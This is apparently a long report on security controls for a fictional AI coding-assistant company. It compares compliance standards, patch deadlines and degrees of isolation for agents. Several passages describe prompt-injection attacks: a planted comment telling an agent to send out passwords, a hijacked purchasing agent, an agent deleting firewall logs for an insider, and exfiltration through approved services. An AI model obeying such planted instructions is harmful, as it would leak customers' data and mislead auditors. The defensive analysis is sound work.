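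A.8.8 would make the biggest difference to Marlpit's patching. It requires a company to obtain information about vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, so Marlpit would have to follow security notices for the serving framework and the gateway as well as for its servers. It would then have to decide whether each flaw affected it, and act. SOC 2's CC7.1 requires a company only to identify flaws and leaves fixing them to a point of focus, while A.8.8 includes both steps in the control itself. But A.8.8 calls only for "appropriate" measures and sets no deadline.

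A.8.22 would require Marlpit to separate groups of systems on its network, which SOC 2 mentions only as something to consider. This might separate the gateway from the machines that run the agent's code, but it wouldn't help if both ran on the same machine, because the control only covers networks. A.8.9 might help in that case, since Marlpit could document secure settings for the agent's container, such as no internet access, and check them regularly. But A.8.9 requires a company to manage whatever settings it chooses, so Marlpit would still have to choose these.

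A.8.31 is hard to apply to a coding agent. Companies separate development from production to keep unfinished code away from live systems and customer data, but Marlpit's agent runs unfinished code in production as part of the service it sells. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the agent's workspace is a development environment that Marlpit needs to separate from production. Marlpit could reply that the control applies only to its own engineers' work. The wording supports either reading, though treating the workspace as a development environment is closer to the control's purpose.

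The secure coding controls apply more clearly, because engineers could use them to require that Marlpit's own software treat the model's output as untrusted. Code that the agent writes for customers is probably outside these controls, since it is part of the customers' software.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't incorporate any of this by reference. It names only one other standard whose contents can count as requirements, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. Annex D says that an AI system also contains ordinary components and that information security applies to the whole system. It adds that an organisation with security objectives "can" also implement ISO/IEC 27001. But Annex D is informative, so an auditor can't record a breach of it. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the ISO text as a European standard without modification, so the European edition has the same gap.

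An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee a particular control either. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard has a statement of applicability, and the certification body DQS explains that its Annex A is a list of possible controls that an organisation can supplement from other sources. Organisations therefore select controls under both standards, although the Cloud Security Alliance contrasts the two annexes by describing the one in ISO/IEC 42001 as a set from which organisations select. The standards differ in how hard it is to leave out a security control. Marlpit would struggle to justify excluding A.8.8 under ISO/IEC 27001 when it runs software from several outside projects. Under ISO/IEC 42001 it doesn't have to explain the absence of such a control, because Annex A doesn't list one.

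### Marlpit's statement of applicability

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, auditors treat the statement of applicability as their main guide to an organisation's controls. An organisation can exclude a control if its risk assessment doesn't show a need for it and it isn't required by a law, contract or other outside obligation. Marlpit's statement might contain these entries.

| Control | Marlpit's entry | What an auditor can challenge |
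|---|---|---|
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Excluded, because Marlpit downloads its model and does not train it | Little, unless Marlpit has adjusted the model with customers' code |
| A.5.5 Societal impacts | Excluded, because a coding assistant has no effect on society | Clause 6 requires an assessment of effects on societies in any case |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Excluded for open-source software, because nobody supplies it under contract | The guidance mentions software libraries, and clause 8 covers products from outside |
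| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included, with a quarterly patch review | Whether the process can handle a critical flaw between reviews, and whether staff follow it |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Included, with the time and user of each request | Whether the logs show if the agent is working as intended |
| Sandbox for the agent (not in Annex A) | Absent, because Marlpit considers the risk acceptable | How Marlpit reached that conclusion |

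Marlpit's exclusion of A.7.6 is reasonable, but the next two exclusions are weak. It can leave A.5.5 out of its statement, but a clause it can't leave out requires much the same work. As for suppliers, although a volunteer project isn't a supplier in the usual commercial sense, clause 8 refers to "externally provided processes, products or services", and a downloaded serving framework is plainly an external product.

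The absence of a sandbox is harder to challenge. Suppose Marlpit scores each risk's likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and treats any result above 12 as unacceptable. The standard allows this method because it doesn't prescribe a scale. If Marlpit scores the risk that its agent follows a stranger's instructions as 2 for likelihood and 5 for consequences, the result is 10 and the company doesn't need to act. With a 3 for likelihood, the result would be 15 and Marlpit would need a control.

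An auditor can question the likelihood score of 2, because the standard requires the company to assess the "realistic likelihood" of a risk and the agent reads outside code every day. If Marlpit has no data to support its score, the auditor might also find that the assessment doesn't produce valid results, which the standard requires. But Marlpit could then install a filter for suspicious text, argue that this brings the likelihood back to 2, and continue without a sandbox. Its managers could also have set the limit at 15 from the beginning. An auditor can check that the reasoning is consistent and that management approved it, but has little basis for overriding the company's view of acceptable risk.

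Even so, ISO/IEC 42001 has one advantage here over SOC 2. It requires Marlpit to document the risks it identifies and show in the statement how it deals with them, whereas under SOC 2 Marlpit could never write a control for its agent. Its ISO/IEC 42001 records should therefore contain some evidence of the missing sandbox. Customers may never see that evidence, because the organisation makes its list of controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", while a SOC 2 Type 2 report describes the controls and the tests.

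Marlpit could also narrow the certificate's scope. If it covered "design and development of the coding assistant", the servers that run the assistant might fall outside it. Marlpit would have to consider its customers' requirements when setting the scope, and an auditor could argue that customers care most about the running service. Someone who saw only the certificate would have to notice that its wording doesn't mention operation.

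### Running the two systems together

Because the two standards share a structure, a company that wants both certificates can use one internal audit programme, one management review and one risk process for both. Marlpit could assess prompt injection once, under both standards, and choose a sandbox as the treatment. Working from the same risk register, it would then apply A.8.8 to the framework's known flaws and carry out an impact assessment for the people a failure might harm.

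In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) tried to work out where the information security management system should end and the AI management system should begin. He compared IT-Grundschutz, a detailed German security catalogue compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with an AI security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For common uses of AI, he listed the infrastructure, looked for parts of the catalogue that covered it, and noted what they did not cover.

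He found that many existing parts still applied, including those on cloud services, outsourcing, general software and Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. For the rest, he proposed four new modules, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. His method keeps the existing security controls, extends some for AI, and adds new ones where none fit. A management system under ISO/IEC 42001 would then be added on top of these controls to cover matters such as transparency and data quality.

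For a company like Marlpit, much of the work on containers and updates therefore belongs in the ordinary security system. Pötsch also notes that the ISO standards don't clearly define the boundary between the two systems. Without both, a risk can go unmanaged because the AI team assumes that the security team handles containers, while the security team regards the agent as the AI team's responsibility. But his paper is a short proposal, mainly about how Germany could implement the EU's AI Act, and it doesn't report a trial in any organisation.

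### Conformity and the security of the deployed system

Because the certificate covers a management system, a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without having a secure product. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a method for showing how large the gap between conformity and security can be. It breaks clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions. An assessor answers each one from the evidence and decides whether the question concerns governance or a technical layer, such as sensors, communications or the AI's decisions. The assessor also scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects, including whether anyone monitors it and whether it improves over time. Fixed rules then turn these judgements into an audit finding and a recommended action.

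The researchers tested the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that operates mobile robots. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed. Only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) reached the researchers' "high assurance" level, which requires good average scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination between layers. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% when they changed the thresholds and how they combined scores.

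The researchers wrote Meridian's documents and deliberately gave the company a mixture of strong and weak practices, so these percentages don't show how common the problem is. The researchers also designed the scoring, and they haven't shown that two assessors would give the same scores. A low score means there is little evidence of monitoring or improvement, but the control itself might still work well. Meridian would also be unlikely to get a certificate as it stood, because the assessment found seven major nonconformities, the most serious kind of audit finding.

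The weaknesses they gave Meridian are more useful than the percentages because a real company could easily have them. Its statement of applicability recorded some controls as implemented without evidence that they operated. Its scope left out the network that carried commands and stop messages to the robots. It relied on a supplier's perception model without fully checking it, and nobody monitored how well its models performed in use. Marlpit's equivalents would be a patch review that exists only in the statement of applicability, a scope that omits the production servers, and an open-source gateway that nobody has assessed.

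The assessor assigned 127 of the 159 questions to governance and only 32 to any technical layer, which also suggests that the standard contains little technical security. Another assessor might divide them differently, but the balance fits the clauses, which deal mostly with policies, plans, reviews and records.

Surve and colleagues' method identifies where the audit evidence is thin, so that a company knows where to carry out technical tests such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. They don't offer it as a replacement for those tests, and it doesn't look for software vulnerabilities or measure whether an attacker could exploit them. If Marlpit's auditor found a documented process for outside components but no evidence that anyone monitored them, the sensible next step would be to check which version of the serving framework was running and try to exploit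 that version's known flaws.

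## How quickly must flaws in AI components be patched?

SOC 2 and the two ISO standards set no deadline for patching, but some other rulebooks do. Their limits for the most dangerous flaws range from 12 hours to a month. None of these rulebooks currently binds Marlpit, but its quarterly patch review would be too slow to meet any of their limits.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Deadline | Who decides how serious a flaw is |
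|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies that choose to | The company sets its own | The company |
| PCI DSS | Firms that handle payment cards | One month for critical flaws | The company |
| Cyber Essentials | Organisations that want the certificate | 14 days for critical and high-risk flaws | The supplier, or a public score |
| CISA directive BOD 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade | Mostly CISA |
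| FedRAMP | Cloud services certified for US government use | 12 hours to 192 days | The cloud provider |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | A warning to the authorities within 24 hours; no fixed number of days for the patch | Does not arise: the duty covers any flaw under attack |

### The deadlines and their exceptions

PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, requires a company to install a patch for a critical vulnerability within one month of the patch's release. Version 4.0.1 restored older wording that applies this limit only to critical vulnerabilities, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published*. The company sets its own time frames for other patches. It also rates vulnerabilities itself, and the Council's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities* confirms that it need not accept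 anyone else's rating. A company could therefore rate a flaw in its serving framework "high" rather than critical because the server is on a private network, and take more than a month to patch it.

The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) leaves organisations little choice over how quickly to patch. Its 14-day deadline applies if the supplier calls the flaw critical or high-risk, or if the flaw scores 7 or more on CVSS, a public severity scale that runs to 10. It also applies if the supplier gives no severity. The NCSC says a longer wait would be a serious risk and a shorter one may not be practical.

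The scheme fits open-source AI software awkwardly, though. Its definition of software includes libraries, so a serving framework counts. The custom parts of web applications are out of scope, which probably exempts much of what Marlpit wrote itself. All software must be "licensed and supported", meaning a vendor has committed to regular fixes and given a date when they will end. Few volunteer projects have done either. Read literally, the rule would require Marlpit to remove its gateway or cut it off from the internet.

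The newest American rule, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, starts from the danger a flaw poses. Agencies must answer four questions about each flaw, namely whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list of flaws that attackers have already used, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success would give total or only partial control. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, so each agency has to work out only whether outsiders can reach its system.

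Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by a company that sells vulnerability software, explains the resulting deadlines:

- Three days, plus a check for signs of a break-in, if the flaw is on the list and gives total control.
- Three days without that check for some unlisted flaws, such as one on an exposed system that attackers can exploit automatically to take total control.
- 14 days for most other listed flaws and several dangerous unlisted ones.
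- 60 days for some lower-risk combinations.
- The next system upgrade if the answer to all four questions is reassuring.

The directive replaced one from 2021 that gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws on the list and six months for older ones. The new deadlines are stricter for a few flaws but much looser for many. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and about 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies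 must meet them from 7 December 2026.

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, brought its rule forward to the same date. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sorts services into classes A to D, and flaws by how much they could harm agencies, whether attackers could probably exploit them and whether they are reachable from the internet. For the worst flaws, the limit is 12 hours in class D, two days in class C and four days in classes A and B. For minor flaws, it can be as long as 192 days.

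These limits are less strict than they look. They are worded as "should", and the time starts once the provider has evaluated the flaw, which may be some time after the patch comes out. The provider can also meet them by reducing the danger first, for instance by taking a server off the internet, and installing the patch later. But FedRAMP (2026) describes the figures as maximums and plans to revoke the certification of any service that isn't following the rules after 7 March 2027. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a provider who recklessly rates flaws as unlikely to be exploited will damage its certification. FedRAMP also states in its notice that monthly scanning, which most of its older certified services relied on, is insufficient. Marlpit scans monthly, which could satisfy CC7.1 in a SOC 2 examination.

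The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act set short deadlines for reporting exploited flaws, but none for fixing them. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer could therefore take six months to write the fix without breaking any of these reporting duties. Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes.

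However, the reporting duty does cover products already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports, though nobody has to search old products for flaws, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The reporting platform also serves "open-source software stewards", as ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls them, so the authorities may hear about attacks on some of the free software that AI companies use. Marlpit would probably count as a manufacturer if it sold a plug-in that customers install in their code editors.

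### How fast attackers move

Whether 30 days is a reasonable window depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw. Published estimates range from 80 days after disclosure to a week before the patch exists, mainly because they cover different flaws and measure from different starting points.

The largest count is in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws. It covers the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's CVE entry to the earliest evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 116 of the flaws (23%), attacks had begun by the day the entry was published. Attacks on another 75 began within 31 days. The remaining 304 took longer, including 55 that took more than four years.

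Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. CISA's list is far more selective than VulnCheck's. The report also counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Focusing on new flaws would lower the median, because it excludes flaws that attackers start exploiting three years after publication.

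*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws a mean of seven days before a patch was released. The annual study draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The mean was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower the mean a lot, so it is a poor guide to how soon attackers exploit an ordinary flaw in an ordinary library.

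VulnCheck's counts are the most useful for judging a 30-day window. Suppose every fix was ready on the day a flaw was published, and a company installed it about a month later. Attackers would already have been using 191 of the 495 flaws (39%). Cutting the window to three days would put the company ahead of attackers on at most 75 more flaws (15%). For the 116 flaws that attackers had already used by publication, faster patching would only shorten the company's exposure. That is still worth doing, because attacks on a flaw usually continue after the first one and most companies are not the first victim.

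Marlpit's quarterly review is much worse, because attackers would be using more than half of the flaws in VulnCheck's sample by the end of a three-month wait.

All these samples contain only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to its list for every 100 published in the period. This is the best argument for CISA's approach, since a company that treats every flaw as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws nobody attacks. Many organisations take more than 30 days to fix even the flaws that attackers exploit. CISA officials, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, wrote in a blog post quoted by CyberScoop that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to do so had risen to 43 days.

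### What AI has changed so far

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Project Glasswing, as the arrangement was called, was meant to let software makers repair their products first. The same month, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack from months to hours. Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws, and to begin with internet-facing systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

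According to VulnCheck, published CVE entries grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws grew by 10%. VulnCheck also traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, of which VulnCheck could match 126 to published CVE entries. Attackers had used one of those 126. VulnCheck concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

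That conclusion may be right about flaws that AI finds, but it doesn't settle whether AI helps attackers exploit flaws that others found. VulnCheck's comparison records who discovered a flaw, not how the attacker built the attack. An attacker who reads a public security notice and has a model write the exploit would appear in the data as an ordinary case. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If Epoch is right, the most dangerous time for a company like Marlpit is after a flaw becomes public and before the company installs the fix, which is the period a patch window governs.

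The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Over the same period, the share of flaws under attack by publication day fell from 29% to 23%, and the number attacked within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, in line with 2024 and 2025. If AI were already speeding up attackers in general, early attacks should have increased. Kutscher also doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. But VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, more capable models have come into general use since then, and evidence of attacks often surfaces late. It would be unwise to set a patch window on the assumption that these figures will hold.

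For now, the more certain effect is that companies will have many more findings to sort. Under a policy of fixing findings "according to severity and business impact", such as Marlpit's, a busy team can postpone a dangerous finding along with the rest without breaking the policy.

### Why AI components are harder to patch

VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, about 6% of all the exploited flaws it counted. The affected products include Ollama, which runs models, the LiteLLM gateway, and several tools for building agents. Many are open source, and they tend to hold passwords and keys for other services. Rapid7 describes the weaknesses in model servers and similar software as familiar, such as poor login checks and unsafe reading of stored data. Ordinary patching would fix most of these if companies did it in time.

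A flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, shows how much the choice of patching window matters. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let outsiders run code on a Langflow server, and users could fix it by upgrading to version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025. The 14-day window in Cyber Essentials would have ended on 14 April, and a one-month window at the end of April. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May and gave agencies until 26 May to fix it. If Marlpit had used Langflow and held a patch review on 30 March, its next review would have been at the end of June, eight weeks after CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

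CISA's list also omits some flaws that attackers use. In 2026 VulnCheck watched attackers break into Langflow servers through two newer flaws, neither of which CISA had listed when VulnCheck published its study. The attackers stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed software that mines cryptocurrency, and tried to move on to other systems. A company that rushed to patch only listed flaws would not have rushed to patch these. BOD 26-04 would still give an agency three days to patch if the server was exposed, the attack could be automated, and the attack gave total control.

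Engineers often "pin" their software, recording the exact version of every package and installing only those versions. Pinning keeps a product stable and protects it from malicious new releases, such as the ones attackers published under LiteLLM's name in 2026, but it also blocks fixes until somebody changes the recorded version. Cyber Essentials requires automatic updates "where possible", and Marlpit would have to argue that they aren't possible for a serving framework that it must test before each upgrade. Fast-moving projects often put fixes only into their latest version, so a company that is six months behind must accept six months of other changes to get one fix.

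One pinned package can also delay the patching of another. PyTorch, the library on which most serving frameworks depend, has a setting that is supposed to load a model file without running any code hidden in it. In April 2025 the project's security advisory for CVE-2025-32434 disclosed that a malicious file could bypass the setting in versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0, released that January, had already fixed the flaw. Until the advisory appeared, a company that rushed only the updates labelled as security fixes had no reason to hurry this one. And because frameworks often require one exact version of PyTorch, some companies would have had to upgrade the whole framework first. Upgrading doesn't remove malicious model files, so if Marlpit had already downloaded one, it would have to delete the file and check what it had done.

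### Flaws with no patch

A deadline that runs from the release of a patch never starts if the maker doesn't accept that there is a flaw. The best-known case is Ray, Anyscale's framework for spreading AI work across many machines. The entry for CVE-2023-48022 describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code through Ray's job submission system. It also records Anyscale's objection that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers for months. Ray is also among the AI products on VulnCheck's list for 2026.

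Anyscale's position is reasonable, since plenty of software is safe only behind a firewall and this isn't usually considered a bug. But users who had put Ray on the open internet had no patch to install, and a scanning tool that skips disputed entries would not have flagged the issue. They had to take their servers off the internet or restrict who could reach them. Later versions of Ray added a login check that an administrator has to turn on.

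The rulebooks handle this case differently. The 14-day deadline in Cyber Essentials starts when the vendor releases an update, although its separate firewall rules would require an organisation to block unapproved connections from outside. The PCI DSS deadline also starts at release. According to Wiley Rein, CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. FedRAMP's rule fits best because it covers exposures as well as CVE entries, and its deadline starts from the provider's own evaluation. A provider that discovered an exposed Ray server would have to treat it as a vulnerability, regardless of Anyscale's view.

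There may never be a patch for prompt injection, so it can't show up as an overdue patch, and a report showing that patches were applied on time can leave it out. Under FedRAMP's approach, a provider that can't fully fix a weakness should reduce it promptly, keep reducing it, and design its service so that flaws do less harm by default. For a coding agent, that would mean removing its access to passwords and the internet within days of recognising the problem, and recording prompt injection as a vulnerability that remains open.

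## Must AI agents and model servers be isolated?

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to run its AI agent in a sandbox or to give each customer a separate model server. Security agencies and AI developers recommend isolating agents, and the case for this is strong when an agent, like Marlpit's, runs code it has written. The case for giving each customer a separate model server is weaker, because it costs much more than sharing one.

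### Prompt injection uses access the agent already has

Access controls normally check who is making a request and whether that account has permission. An agent following injected instructions can pass both checks because it logs in with its own credentials and does something its account is allowed to do, while the person who planted the instructions never logs in.

Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use, and to consider the worst result. For Marlpit, the worst result depends on where the agent's code runs and which credentials it can reach.

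The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, gives the example of an organisation that grants its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. An auditor who sampled them would see an authorised account acting within its permissions.

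In another example from the guidance, an agent that installs patches can write to files across all the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group that has those privileges.

### Five degrees of isolation

When a program opens a file or connects to a network, it sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel serves every program on the machine, so an attacker who exploits a serious flaw in it can often take over all of them. The degrees of isolation differ mainly in how much of the kernel untrusted code can reach.

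The lightest option is a restricted process. The code runs directly on the host's kernel, but the operating system enforces rules about which files it can change and which addresses it can contact. The rules also cover any programs the code starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a check inside the agent's own software can inspect a command before it runs but can't control what the command launches. Restricted processes are fast. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents' code on Linux, aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds. However, restricted processes offer little protection against a flaw in the kernel, and a rule that is too generous can let the code reach files or addresses it shouldn't.

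A container gives code its own view of the machine, with separate files and a separate list of running programs. Its main weakness is that it shares the host's kernel. Most software teams already know how to use containers. The overhead hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks, but *Sandlock* describes it as disproportionate for a single Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

The next step is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work. The best-known example, Google's gVisor, intercepts the code's requests and handles them itself where it can, which leaves fewer ways to attack the real kernel. It makes programs slower, and some build tools have trouble with it because they depend on fine details of the real kernel's behavior. NVIDIA prefers it to a plain container but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of a full virtual machine.

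A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, so an attacker must break both that kernel and the program that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud business uses to run customers' code, is one such program, and it stays simple by giving each virtual machine only a few simulated devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that its sandbox, built on Firecracker, starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, so a company can use a new one for every job. NVIDIA says that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model.

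Untrusted code running on its own physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a processor with anything else. The company pays for the machine even when it is idle, and still has to control the machine's network access.

These degrees are not a strict ranking. *SideKernel* (2026), a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs. But it leaves open how microVMs compare with macOS's own process restrictions, which let processes share a kernel but enforce detailed rules inside it. The answer depends on which attacks a company expects and whether its engineers have set up the sandbox properly.

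### Limits on networks, credentials and customers

A microVM alone would not protect Marlpit's customers from a comment that tells the agent to send out their passwords. If the project folder contains passwords and the internet connection is open, the agent can send them without escaping the microVM. Marlpit therefore also has to restrict what enters and leaves the sandbox.

The usual network rule is to block all outgoing connections except those on a short approved list, and to enforce this from outside the sandbox so that the agent can't change it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that where companies had set strict limits, NVIDIA's security testers had to attack through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They could still often persuade the agent to reveal credentials in the chat window. Data can also leave through approved services. Researchers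 showed this in 2026 for a sandbox that NVIDIA had developed, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is therefore safer. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A program on the host adds the real credential when a request goes to an approved address, and removes it from the reply. Similarly, in the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a program outside the sandbox holds the customer's GitHub credentials and checks, for example, which branch of the project the agent is changing. An attacker can still misuse whatever the outside program allows, so its permissions need to be narrow. Somebody must also build and maintain such a program for each service the agent uses.

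A company should also give each customer a separate sandbox, and ideally delete it after each job. Otherwise one customer's code or passwords may still be there when the next customer's job begins. Deleting the sandbox means that each job starts from scratch and has to download the same packages again. Separate sandboxes protect customers from each other, but not from malicious instructions in their own projects.

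A sandboxed agent can still do harm through the files it changes. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with permission to change a project can alter its code. A developer may later run that code outside any sandbox. NVIDIA says companies should block agents from changing configuration files, including those in the project, because other programs may act on them automatically.

### When the boundary itself fails

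The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use a graphics processor, so many companies that run models in containers depend on it. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a critical flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2024-0132) that could let code in a container reach the host. In February 2025 it issued another fix (CVE-2025-23359) after researchers found a way around the first.

Another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, followed in July 2025. *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10. According to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025), it affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 and could let an attacker take full control of the host. Wiz, the security company that found it, was particularly concerned about cloud services that run different customers' AI workloads on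 the same machines.

Isolation therefore depends on patching. Until the next quarterly patch review, customers whose containers shared a host would be much less protected from each other than Marlpit's system description implied. Running each container in its own microVM would give Marlpit a second barrier between customers while it waited for the fix.

In 2024 Wiz also reported problems at two companies that host other people's models, Hugging Face and Replicate. The problems could have let an attacker reach other customers' models or data, and both companies addressed them. Hosting companies face a greater risk than Marlpit because they run models that strangers upload, and a model file can contain code. Marlpit would face the same risk if it began accepting customers' own models.

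### Case one: Marlpit's agent

A microVM for each job is a sensible choice for an agent that reads strangers' code and runs its own. The microVM should hold no lasting credentials and connect only to a short list of approved addresses. Marlpit could instead justify a user-space kernel, or perhaps a well-maintained container, if it applied the other limits strictly. Running the agent beside the gateway, with the gateway's keys in reach, would be hard to justify on security grounds, but Marlpit could do that and still present a respectable set of access controls.

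Suppose the agent has its own account, which can read every customer's code because its engineers found that easier than issuing a credential for each job. The gateway is on the same server.

| Marlpit's control | Evidence an auditor might accept | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved accounts can use production systems | A list of accounts with an approval for each, including the agent's | Read any customer's code through its approved account |
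| Managers review access every quarter | Signed reviews | Keep its broad access, because the managers think it needs it |
| Production is separate from the office network | A network diagram and firewall settings | Read the gateway's keys, which are already on the production side |
| Staff get an alert after repeated failed logins | A sample of alerts | Follow a stranger's instructions without a single failed login |

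If all four controls worked as Marlpit described, they would support its case under CC6.1, on access, and CC6.6, on outside threats, but the agent could still give away all of the company's data.

An auditor does have some grounds to object. CC6.3 requires a company to consider "least privilege", the principle that an account should have only the access its work needs, and an account that can read every customer's code is hard to reconcile with that. If Marlpit promises in its contracts to keep each customer's code confidential, it also needs controls that stop one customer's agent from reading another's code. SOC 2 could therefore require Marlpit to separate its customers, and giving each one a container with a narrow credential would probably be enough.

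It is less likely to require Marlpit to protect a customer from instructions in that customer's own project. Marlpit may have listed keeping passwords out of the code as the customer's responsibility. A careful auditor might still ask for a sandbox under CC6.8, which covers malicious software, but another might accept a filter or a warning to users.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the result still depends on Marlpit's risk assessment, which scored the likelihood of prompt injection at 2 out of 5. An auditor who questioned that score could now cite official guidance from five countries and David C's advice to assume that the model will be fooled. That makes the low score harder to defend, though Marlpit's managers could still accept the higher risk if the company's rules allowed it.

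### Case two: the shared model server

Marlpit's serving framework handles requests from many customers at once in the same running program, because a graphics processor works most efficiently on several requests together. A container or microVM around the server protects the rest of Marlpit's systems if an attacker takes over the framework, but it does not separate the customers inside from one another. That separation depends on the framework's code and on the software that checks each customer's key and returns each answer to the right customer.

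Information can leak between customers here even without a break-in. Many frameworks save their work on a piece of text and reuse it when the same text arrives again. If customers share that saved work, one may be able to tell from an unusually fast reply that another recently sent the same text. Marlpit can keep the saved work separate for each customer, but it would then have to repeat some calculations.

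Separate servers cost far more. If ten customers each use a tenth of one graphics processor's capacity, Marlpit needs one processor for a shared server but ten for dedicated servers, each with its own copy of the model and idle most of the time. This may be worth paying for if a customer has very sensitive code and a large budget, but few do. For the rest, a shared server is reasonable if Marlpit patches the framework quickly and allows access only through the gateway. The server also shouldn't run customers' code or hold credentials for their systems, so that an attacker who breaks in finds less to steal. The attacker could still read requests to the server, which contain customers' source code.

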